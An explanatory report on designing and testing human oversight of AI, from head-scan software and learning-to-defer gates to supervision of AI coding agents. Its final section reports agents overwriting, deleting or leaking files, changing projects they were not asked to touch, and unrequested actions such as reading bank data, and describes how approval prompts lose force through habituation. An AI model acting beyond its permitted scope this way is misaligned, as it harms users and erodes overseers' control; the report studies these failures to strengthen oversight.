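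HEART has been tested more than most methods of its kind. In a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, 30 assessors estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true values the researchers knew. Ten assessors used HEART and the others used two rival methods. The estimates correlated with the true values, and no method did clearly better than the rest. Across all three methods, 72% of the estimates were "precise", which meant within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of 0.056 would count as precise if the true value were anywhere between 0.0056 and 0.56.

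Bell and Holroyd also warn that two assessors can reach very different results for the same task. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues' eight nurses disagreed about which type of task they were assessing. Some argued for "complex" because the ward left no time to correct mistakes, but the group settled on "very familiar". For the familiar type, the researchers used updated tables that give a nominal error probability of 0.002, five times the original figure. The original figure for the complex type is still 80 times that updated value.

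Some researchers have tried to make the judgements more rigorous. Aghaei and colleagues recorded each expert's confidence and gave confident opinions more weight. This helps only if confident experts are also more accurate.

In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) looked for evidence on the method's error-producing conditions. They went through about 25,000 papers and online sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 effects, including those for time shortage and weak signals, sometimes because they had found nothing to contradict the original value. They raised the other six, including the effect of inconsistent displays and procedures, which went from 1.2 to 3. They also added distraction, with a maximum effect of 4. Williams invented the method, so this was not an independent review, though he and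 Bell openly acknowledge the gaps.

HEART is more useful for comparing designs, because the nominal probability cancels out. If a new staffing plan cut the proportion for time shortage from 0.4 to 0.1, the time factor would fall from 5 to 2 and the estimated error probability would fall by 60%. Sharper images that cut the weak-signal proportion from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the estimate by about 49%. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues compared two sets of drug labels this way, and the estimated error probability was more than 40% lower with the labels designed for easy reading. This result is structured expert opinion rather than a count of errors, because the nurses judged the proportions after handling both sets.

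### Writing a requirement that a design can fail

A testable requirement specifies the people, the conditions, the measure and the limit. "The radiologist shall remain vigilant" is not a useful requirement, because no test could show that a design had failed to meet it.

The limit should depend on how much harm the hospital is prepared to accept. Chavoshi and colleagues' results imply that their software misses about 120 bleeds in every 10,000 scans. If the hospital decides that no more than six of those should also get past the radiologist, the radiologist may miss at most 5% of them. The requirement could then read: "Radiologists working at their normal pace, with the software's output visible and the usual interruptions, must catch at least 95% of the bleeds that the software misses." A second requirement must limit false overrides, because otherwise a design could pass by making radiologists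 suspicious of everything.

HEART's estimate of 5.6% is just over the 5% limit, but it is too uncertain to show whether the design would pass. Other evidence suggests the requirement is very demanding. In Taib and colleagues' mammography study, readers caught a median of 39% of the cancers their software had missed. If radiologists turn out to catch far fewer than 95% of these cancers, the hospital can make the software more sensitive, pay for second readings or decide not to buy it. All of these are cheaper before release.

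Aviation has gone furthest in writing such requirements for AI. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out 165 of them in eight areas, drawing on decades of human factors research. A sudden event can startle pilots and disrupt their thinking for about 20 seconds, so a safe design can't depend on a lone pilot working out the problem in that time. One of the prototypes behind the requirements therefore directs the pilot's attention to the relevant instruments, while leaving the pilot in charge.

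The project applied the requirements to this prototype and two others, one that helps crews choose a new airport and one that takes over repetitive tasks in a control tower. The design teams found the approach acceptable, which is encouraging, but prototypes cannot show whether the requirements prevent accidents.

### Simulation with real users

In a simulation, designers can present failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in real work. The aviation project recruited licensed pilots and controllers as participants. A hospital should likewise recruit radiologists who will use the tool, including those on night shifts.

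A hospital could compare several displays before anyone has trained the final model. Dratsch and colleagues attached invented AI ratings to real mammograms, and the hospital could add invented flags to stored head scans in the same way.

When a design is tested against a requirement, the working conditions need more care than the software. Boeing's simulator tests, for example, left out the other alarms that the airline crews faced. A radiologist who reads 50 test scans with no phone calls and no queue has an easier job than the one the requirement describes.

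### What a test can prove

Suppose radiologists catch all 60 seeded errors in a test, where each error is a bleed that the software missed. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky.

If people miss a share *m* of errors, and each miss is independent, the chance that they catch *n* errors in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all 60 seeded errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so researchers who see one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so the radiologists would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss to show that their miss rate is below 1%.

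One miss in 60 raises the upper limit to about 7.7%, so the design would fail. Even if radiologists truly missed only 2% of errors, the design would fail about 70% of the time. A fairer test would use 93 seeded errors and allow one miss. Passing it would also demonstrate a miss rate below 5%.

The result applies to the group. If ten radiologists handle six errors each, a perfect score by one radiologist shows only that their own miss rate is below about 39%. One weak radiologist could easily go unnoticed among nine strong ones.

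Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. A test seeded with sixty large bleeds would not show how often people catch small ones. The best source is therefore the software's own past misses, confirmed by later scans or the patient's outcome, although these leave out kinds of error that nobody has seen yet.

Rarity is the hardest condition to reproduce. The software misses a bleed in about 1.2% of scans, so a test at the natural rate would need 5,000 scans to include 60 errors and 25,000 to include 300. A department that reads 4,000 head scans a month would need more than five weeks for the smaller test and more than six months for the larger one. Researchers can save time by putting 60 errors into 200 scans, but the prevalence effect will then probably make the catch rate higher than it would be in normal work. A hospital could instead spread the seeded errors over several months of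 live work, as airports do with fictitious weapons.

The same reasoning applies to tests without seeded errors. Gaube and colleagues report that changes to air traffic control systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. The strength of this evidence depends on how many situations in those weeks could have led to an incident.

### Monitoring after release

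Once the software is in use, the hospital no longer knows the right answer to every case, so it has to watch for indirect signs of trouble. For head-scan software, Gaube and colleagues list changes in the number of alerts, clusters of overrides, technical support requests, slower processing, and unusual patterns of use after an update.

A warning sign is more useful if someone has decided in advance how large a change should prompt an investigation. Chavoshi and colleagues' software flagged about 7.7% of scans. A department with 4,000 scans a month would therefore expect about 310 flags, and the count would fall below 275 by chance in only about one month in 40. A count below that might mean that the software has become less sensitive, that some images are not reaching it or that the hospital is treating different patients.

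To learn how radiologists respond to flags, the hospital needs to track the override rate and the time from flag to report, and to keep seeding a small number of errors. Counting the flags doesn't measure that response. The hospital should also look at small groups of patients separately, because an overall average can hide a serious problem in one of them.

### The Dagstuhl template

The template that Gaube and colleagues developed from their Dagstuhl seminar can be used to record who is responsible for all of this monitoring. Its task layer describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. Its oversight layer describes the work of keeping that task safe, with matching headings for the oversight task, technology, personnel and organisation.

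Oversight then follows a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The group distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which means enforcing rules and contracts. This table summarises the group's head-scan example.

| | Radiologist, in real time | Senior radiologists and safety team, systemic |
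|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the AI's output with the images and the patient's history | Reviews error patterns and overrides every week or month |
| Assess risk | Judges the harm if the output is wrong for this patient | Judges whether the problem is widespread or persistent |
| Decide | Uses professional judgement, with fixed rules for critical findings | Follows a set process, such as a safety board |
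| Intervene | Overrides the output or asks for a second opinion | Changes the display, retrains staff or suspends the software |

The group filled in the template for four domains: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head-scan reading. The hiring example exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. In the insulin example, the overseer may be unable to act. People with type 1 diabetes usually oversee their own pumps, but the pumps often adjust the dose while the user is asleep, and a severe overdose can make the user lose consciousness. A designer who records this has a reason to require an alarm that also alerts someone else.

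Members of the group completed the four examples themselves and did not measure whether the exercise improved oversight. A completed template can also be falsely reassuring. For example, "The radiologist monitors AI outputs continuously" is easy to enter in the template, but it is an assumption that still needs testing.

### COM-B

The template shows who should do what, but it is less useful for working out why they don't. Behavioural scientists often use COM-B for that, a model Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West published in 2011. The name stands for capability, opportunity, motivation and behaviour. According to the model, people do something only if they are able to, their surroundings allow it, and they want to do it more than they want to do anything else at that moment.

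Suppose radiologists leave flagged scans unopened for half an hour. They may not know that a flag means "urgent" (capability). The flag may appear in a separate window that they rarely look at, or they may be on the phone to the stroke team (opportunity). Or they may no longer expect to find anything because nearly a third of flags have been false (motivation). Training would help with the first cause but do almost nothing for the other two. Before choosing a remedy, the designer has to find out which cause applies by watching the radiologists work and asking them about the delay.

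The two frameworks overlap. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for a successful intervention include skill, authority, willingness and a feasible action, which fit easily under COM-B's headings. But the template also covers the AI system, its known weaknesses and the links between overseers, which COM-B does not. COM-B works best on one specific behaviour, such as opening a flagged scan. It makes sense to use the template to find the behaviours that safety depends on, and COM-B to investigate why any of them are not happening.

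COM-B's categories are broad enough to fit almost any explanation after the fact, and they don't predict how large an effect a remedy will have. A COM-B analysis therefore produces ideas for the next prototype, which designers still have to test in the simulator.

### When the machine keeps changing

Many of these methods were developed for machines that behaved the same way every time. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* explains that ordinary automation does exactly what its programmers specified, and that an expert can trace why. Aviation's existing requirements also come from decades of experience with such machines. Even so, computerised cockpit displays led to a spate of accidents when they were first introduced, and AI is changing faster than those displays did.

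HEART is dated in this respect, because none of its 38 error-producing conditions describes advice that is wrong but convincing. The nearest is instruments that people have noticed are unreliable, which multiplies the probability of error by at most 1.6. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists made about four times as many errors with wrong suggestions as with right ones, though harder images may explain part of the difference. STPA handles this problem better, because analysts can treat "the radiologist's beliefs about the software are out of date" as one more cause of an unsafe action. They still have to repeat the analysis when the software is used in a new role.

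An update can also make a requirement misleading. Suppose the software misses 100 bleeds a year, of which 80 are fairly visible and 20 are faint. Radiologists catch 98% of the visible ones and 80% of the faint ones, so their overall catch rate is 94% and about six bleeds go unnoticed. An update then enables the software to find 60 of the visible bleeds, so it misses only 40. If radiologists are as good as before at catching each type, the number of unnoticed bleeds falls to about four. But their overall catch rate drops to 89%, because half of the bleeds the software misses are now faint. A hospital that looked only at the catch rate would conclude that the update had made things worse, so it should also set a limit on the number of unnoticed bleeds.

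The seeded errors also go out of date when the software is updated. A test set built from the old version's misses will contain many bleeds that the new version finds, and none of the new mistakes it may make. After each update, the hospital has to collect new errors before it can properly test the radiologists again.

Performance can also change without an update. CIEHF cites an independent study that found a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, much less accurate than its developers' tests had suggested. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could similarly make head-scan software less accurate, so a test in one hospital is weak evidence of how the software will perform in another.

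When software changes every month, improving the tool conflicts with knowing how people perform with it. At 4,000 scans a month, a test that waits for 300 errors to occur naturally would finish about six versions too late. The hospital can ask the supplier to make fewer, larger updates, or it can accept a smaller test with a looser limit, such as the 5% limit that 60 errors can support.

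## Can an AI system adapt to the limits of its overseer?

A requirement that radiologists catch 95% of the software's misses applies one figure to a whole shift, but people's accuracy varies during a shift. Some researchers therefore build an estimate of the person's accuracy into the AI system. The system can use it to decide which cases to pass to the person, when to give advice and how much to give.

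### Learning to defer

To choose which cases to pass on, a learning-to-defer system combines a classifier, which produces an answer, with a gate, which either accepts that answer or sends the case to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the loss that training should minimise as the average, over all cases, of:

(1 − *r*) × [classifier is wrong] + *r* × [expert is wrong]

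Here *r* is 0 if the gate keeps the case and 1 if it defers. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the share of cases that end with a wrong answer. The ideal gate defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that case. If the software's answer has an 80% chance of being right and a radiologist reads 90% of similar scans correctly, the gate should send the scan to the radiologist. This loss treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad, but a hospital would want to weight them differently.

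Engineers cannot minimise the loss directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so they use a smoother substitute. This substitute adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and rewards that answer only on training cases that the expert got right. The gate therefore learns from a record of the expert's past answers.

Handing the whole decision to a person can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine and the person each have access to a different feature of the case, and each is right half the time. Half the final answers are wrong no matter how the system divides the cases between them. A predictor that combines both features does better. In radiology, this might mean asking the doctor whether the patient takes blood thinners instead of asking for a diagnosis.

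The gate can also change how well the person performs by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three gates on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. With a target of deferring 10% of all scans, the gates deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung, so the condition would be much more common in the scans the person saw than in the hospital's scans overall.

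The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were the majority. This is the reverse of the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after a long run of identical ones. Their evidence for this explanation is only exploratory, but the result is a reason to measure people's accuracy on the mix of cases a gate sends them.

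### FALCON

Most learning-to-defer systems assume that the expert's accuracy never changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption in a system they call FALCON. They simulate a person who warms up over the first few cases and then tires, as research on the vigilance decrement suggests. After the peak, the person's accuracy once they have handled *n* cases is:

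floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^[*k*(*n* − *m*)])

The inflection point, *m*, is where accuracy falls fastest, and *k* is the steepness of the fall. In the second of three example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards a floor of 50%, with *k* = 0.09. In a session of 100 cases, *m* is at case 50. The person is about 92% accurate after 20 deferred cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. An AI that is 75% accurate becomes more accurate than the person after about 47 deferred cases.

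The next table shows how many of 100 answers would be right with this person and this AI, depending on the assumptions built into the gate. In the last row, the AI is still 75% accurate overall, but 95% accurate on half of the cases and 55% on the other half.

| Assumption about the person | Cases deferred | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always 92% accurate | All 100 | 72 |
| Always 72% accurate, the average for a full session | None | 75 |
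| Accuracy follows the curve | The first 47 | 81 |
| Accuracy follows the curve, and the AI's accuracy varies by case | The 50 that are hard for the AI | 91 |

Both assumptions of constant performance are partly true, but each makes poor use of either the person's best hours or their worst ones. Most of the improvement comes from reserving the person's limited number of good decisions for the cases where they help most. The last figure is optimistic because the simulated person finds every case equally easy, whereas small bleeds are hard for both radiologists and software.

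FALCON's gate receives the image and the person's workload, which is the number of cases they have handled so far. Deferring a case to the person adds to their workload and makes them less accurate later, so the gate has to account for later cases when it decides. It learns when to defer through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, over many simulated sessions in which it receives a point for each correct final answer.

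Designers can set a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the work. During training, a penalty grows whenever the policy defers too few or too many cases to the person. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, leave the AI with about 40% of the cases. A lower limit could also help people keep their skills, although here its only purpose is to control how the work is divided.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy across every possible division of the work, from all human to all AI.

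| Dataset | Task | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | Recognise 100 types of object | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | Classify samples of colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | Identify the emotion in a photograph | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | Classify microscope images of collagen fibres | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's lead on Cifar100 grew to 4.2 points with a person who tired quickly, even though the researchers had not tuned it to that pattern. With a person who stayed accurate, dividing the work between the person and the AI was no better than leaving it all to the better of the two.

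### Do real reviewers follow the curve?

All these tests used a simulated human, which answered correctly with the probability set by the curve and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. No study has fitted this curve to real reviewers. Zhang and colleagues did run FALCON with figures from a 1997 mammography study, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat the other methods, but that 12-point drop is much smaller than the drop of about 45 points in the worked example.

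Evidence from real work is mixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts who screen mammograms mostly performed better with time on task. One likely reason is that they can look at each image for as long as they need.

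According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, readers in the UK's breast screening programme typically read mammograms from 30 to 50 women without a break, at about two women a minute. At that speed, the example curve would take a reader from 95% accuracy to 73% in 25 minutes. The galaxy volunteers showed no decline over 150 images. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) looked for changes within radiologists' reading sessions and noted that little was known about them. A hospital would therefore need to measure its own reviewers before choosing a curve.

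Mou and colleagues use a gate with no prescribed curve, which also takes as input whether the person's latest deferred answer was right. They tested it by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled everyday photographs. It raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points compared with a gate that ignored time, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

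Most of the benefit came from patterns the gate had learned about each person during training. In simulations, withholding all feedback on the person's answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, adding 0.58 points in one test. But feedback would be harder to get in a hospital, where nobody may know for weeks whether a reading was right.

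### Withholding advice

A system that leaves every decision to the person can still adapt by choosing when to give advice. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model a user's engagement as the probability that they follow the AI's advice. This probability falls by 30% each time the advice repeats what the user would have done anyway. When the user makes a mistake, or the advice prevents one, it recovers 30% of the gap to its maximum. Five redundant pieces of advice in a row would cut engagement from 100% to about 17%.

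Steyvers and Mayer simulated a user who was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's best policy was to stay silent in familiar situations. In one run of 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time with this policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Further simulations with the same settings gave 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. When the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to give advice every time.

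In this model, the AI's advice is always correct, and users can tell whether they would have been right without it. Neither is true of head-scan software. If the software gave no advice, a radiologist also could not tell whether it had found no bleed or had predicted that they didn't need help. Reviewers already miss cancers when an expected alert does not appear, so a system that withholds advice should mark the cases where it has done so.

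In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested an adaptive assistant with 114 people. Participants watched 24 changing numbers for four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene described some of the problems to come. For one group, a voice assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until its speaking time ran out. For the other group, it could shorten alerts about problems the person already expected and use the time saved to announce others.

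People with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% in the other group. The gain was largest in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems (86.0% versus 74.5%). They also understood shortened alerts almost as often as full ones. But their picture of the scene afterwards was no more accurate, which would matter if they had to take over control. The researchers wrote the briefings, so the assistant started with correct information about what people knew. A working system would have to infer this, and Das and colleagues expect that it would sometimes be wrong.

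### Behaviour as the best use of limited resources

FALCON's curve describes how often a person is right, but it cannot predict what they will do when the task changes. Models based on computational rationality are meant to predict this by treating behaviour as the best choice available to someone with limited attention and memory. Das and colleagues note that such models can predict behaviour in activities from typing to driving. For example, a driver who glances at a phone on an empty road may be dividing their attention in a way that usually works. A model of that choice could predict longer glances in a car that steers itself, before anyone builds the car.

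*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the idea to memory. A simulated user sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. The researchers vary the chance, at each step, that the user forgets the object. A user with perfect memory does best to look once and go. A user with a 40% chance of forgetting does best to look for longer, and one with a 70% chance does best to go back and check. A user who forgets immediately does best to guess. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see the extra checking as irrational.

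The researchers also estimated the user's forgetting rate from the user's actions. After 45 steps, the error in the estimate had fallen by 90%. An assistant then used the estimate to choose what help to give. It mostly left users with good memories alone, gave reminders to moderately forgetful users and told the most forgetful which way to go.

These users were simulated with the same model the assistant used to interpret their behaviour. Real people may go back and check because they are careful or because they distrust the display. If a radiologist reopens an earlier scan for either reason, an assistant that can interpret this only as forgetting will offer an unnecessary reminder.

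### Measuring gaze, fatigue and workload

A count of cases does not measure how well someone slept. Van Rooy describes research that estimates mental workload from eye gaze and other bodily signals, with the aim of building systems that respond to fatigue or low confidence. Each signal can change for reasons unrelated to the person's ability to do the job.

| Signal | What it may indicate | What else can affect it |
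|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Where attention is | People can look at something without noticing it |
| Eyelid closure | Drowsiness | Glasses, poor lighting |
| Pupil size | Mental effort | Screen brightness |
| Heart rate | Effort or stress | Exercise, caffeine, illness |
| Electrical activity of the brain | Alertness | Head and muscle movement |
| Response time | Fatigue | Harder cases |

Van Rooy gives no accuracy figures for these measurements. Laboratory studies often train software to distinguish an easy version of a task from a hard one, so high accuracy there may not carry over to a new operator doing different work. In-car cameras are used for a simpler task, estimating where a driver is looking, but Ford's still classified a driver as attentive just before a fatal crash.

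Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alert. Suppose an operator is dangerously tired for 5% of a shift, and a detector flags 90% of those minutes and 10% of the others. The operator would be dangerously tired in only about a third of the flagged minutes. That may be good enough for suggesting a break, but it is weak grounds for taking away someone's work or disciplining them.

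Monitoring also collects sensitive information. Heart and eye data can reveal illness. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's correct answers to monitor individual workers, and they want those records used only for the deferral decision. Van Rooy adds that operators should know about the monitoring and consent to it, but consent means little if they could lose their jobs for refusing.

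Fatigue data could make an operator liable for an accident, but it could also show that an employer kept sending cases to someone it knew was exhausted. Clear rules about who can see the data, and for how long, would therefore protect operators better than a general promise of privacy. Without such rules, operators may hide their fatigue or learn how to avoid triggering the detector, which would make the data less accurate and less fair.

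### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose the gate follows the example curve, but the real person stays 92% accurate all day. The AI takes over after 47 cases, and the team gets about 83 of 100 answers right instead of the 92 the person would have got alone. If the person instead tires twice as early, with the inflection at case 25, the gate sends them about 25 cases that the AI would have handled better, which adds about three errors.

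FALCON has some protection against this because Zhang and colleagues trained it on a range of curves. But its gate receives only the person's workload, so it cannot distinguish a steady reviewer from a tired one who has read the same number of cases. The gate in Mou and colleagues' system can respond to recent mistakes, but it gets information about the person only from deferred cases, so if it stops deferring, it cannot detect that the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. Seeded test cases could also detect recovery and would give an immediate result, but they would take some of the person's time.

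An error in the AI's estimate of its own accuracy may be more dangerous. If a new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy from 75% to 60%, the person in the worked example should keep receiving cases until about the 63rd. A gate still using the old figure would stop sending them at the 47th, so the AI would handle more cases just when it most needs checking. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can reduce human oversight in this way, and say experts should remain able to override the model. To do that, experts also need to see which cases the gate has kept for the AI.

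FALCON can choose only between the AI and one tired person. When the person is 53% accurate and the AI 75%, choosing the AI still gets a quarter of the cases wrong. A hospital could instead call in a second radiologist or give the first one a break. Before letting a gate reassign cases, the hospital could run it in the background for a few months and record what it would have done. It could then compare the likely errors with those under a simple schedule of breaks.

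## What changes when people supervise AI agents?

Software that reads head scans gives an answer and a doctor decides what to do, whereas an AI agent acts itself. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and a language model chooses a step, such as editing a file or sending a message, then uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves more room for agents to misread what the user wants.

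Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who approves each action is therefore mostly judging choices they did not make.

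### Why approving actions differs from checking a diagnosis

Someone approving an AI agent's actions answers dozens of small questions in the middle of other work, whereas a radiologist answers one question about one scan with the images in view. The small risks from each action add up. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a task with 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of including at least one harmful action. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions cuts the chance of harm to about 1%, but one who catches 14% cuts it only to about 8%.

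The consequences are also harder to judge, because an approval prompt usually shows a command without showing what it will do. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but the script's effects depend on code that the prompt does not display.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Most described an agent overwriting, deleting or leaking files, though 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused any known harm. Where the reports made clear whether and when users noticed the harm, about 10% noticed only later and 8% never did. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, at least some of the harm was permanent.

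User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information (a few involved both). Like accident reports, these counts leave out uneventful sessions, so they cannot show how much automatic approval adds to the risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so automatic approval would appear in many reports even if it added no risk.

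### Habituation or justified trust?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions are safe, so this does not prove that users are careless. A rising approval rate could mean that people have stopped checking, or that they have correctly learned to trust the agent.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people review agent-written code differently over time. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a reviewer can approve a proposed change, comment on it or ask for revisions. The researchers analysed 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the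 first and last tenths of their reviews.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approval. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the date explained little more. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

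None of these checks rules out an improvement in the agents' code. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and better agents would raise approval only for agent-written code, which is the pattern the study found. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as closely, so the drop in comments suggests habituation. This argument is weak because reviewers often comment on problems, so equally careful reviewers would leave fewer comments on better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Counting the bugs later found in approved code would help settle the question.

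Another solution is to plant a known error. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

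Better work by the agent cannot explain that fall, because every planted command was dangerous. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of habituation than the code reviews. However, the testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Also, if the vendor did not place the commands at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product.

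Programmers describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. A third of those who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and just under half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Time pressure mattered too, and another interviewee described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

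About 77% of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. We cannot tell from the survey whether they caught more errors as a result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A system that learned its permissions from a tired user's approvals would learn to allow the kinds of requests the user had stopped reading.

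### Limits, plans and clearer prompts

Asking users for approval less often is one way to reduce habituation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval of individual actions and 14 accepted written rules.

A bounded workspace, or sandbox, restricts the files and networks available to an agent, so it can work with fewer permission prompts. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of the harm was outside the project the agent was working on, where a boundary might have prevented it. A boundary does not protect the files inside it. It can also block legitimate work, which leads some users to switch it off. Wang and colleagues add that boundaries tend to widen, because users click "always allow" and products offer no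 systematic way to narrow the permissions again.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes an AI agent's changes reversible by holding them in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden, damaging side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where a user who noticed the problem could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less input from the user. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo reading a secret.

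People can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan concerns what to do, which people mostly decide anyway, and it arrives before they have answered dozens of other prompts. But people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. An approved plan also leaves most of the details open. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asked an agent with access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well.

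Salerno and colleagues suggest that the remaining prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. Actions that are hard to reverse could carry stronger warnings or need a second confirmation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which has had mixed results elsewhere. The researchers did not test it on permission prompts.

### Rules written in advance

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel arrangements. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient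 or amount of money involved.

One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
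|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but also gave less protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than when they approved everything individually (95% CI 8 to 32). The difference between the rules group and the second group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

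Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so few decisions were made in advance. "Never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions and "allow" rules let 15 through. People decided the other 199 themselves and approved 133. The approval rate may be high partly because some of the people most likely to refuse had already chosen "never" and were no longer being asked. That cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps people felt that setting rules had already protected them.

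Some of these approvals may have reflected genuine preferences. In the rules group, 31 people were asked to approve a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. All of them approved it, although the task did not require the call. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

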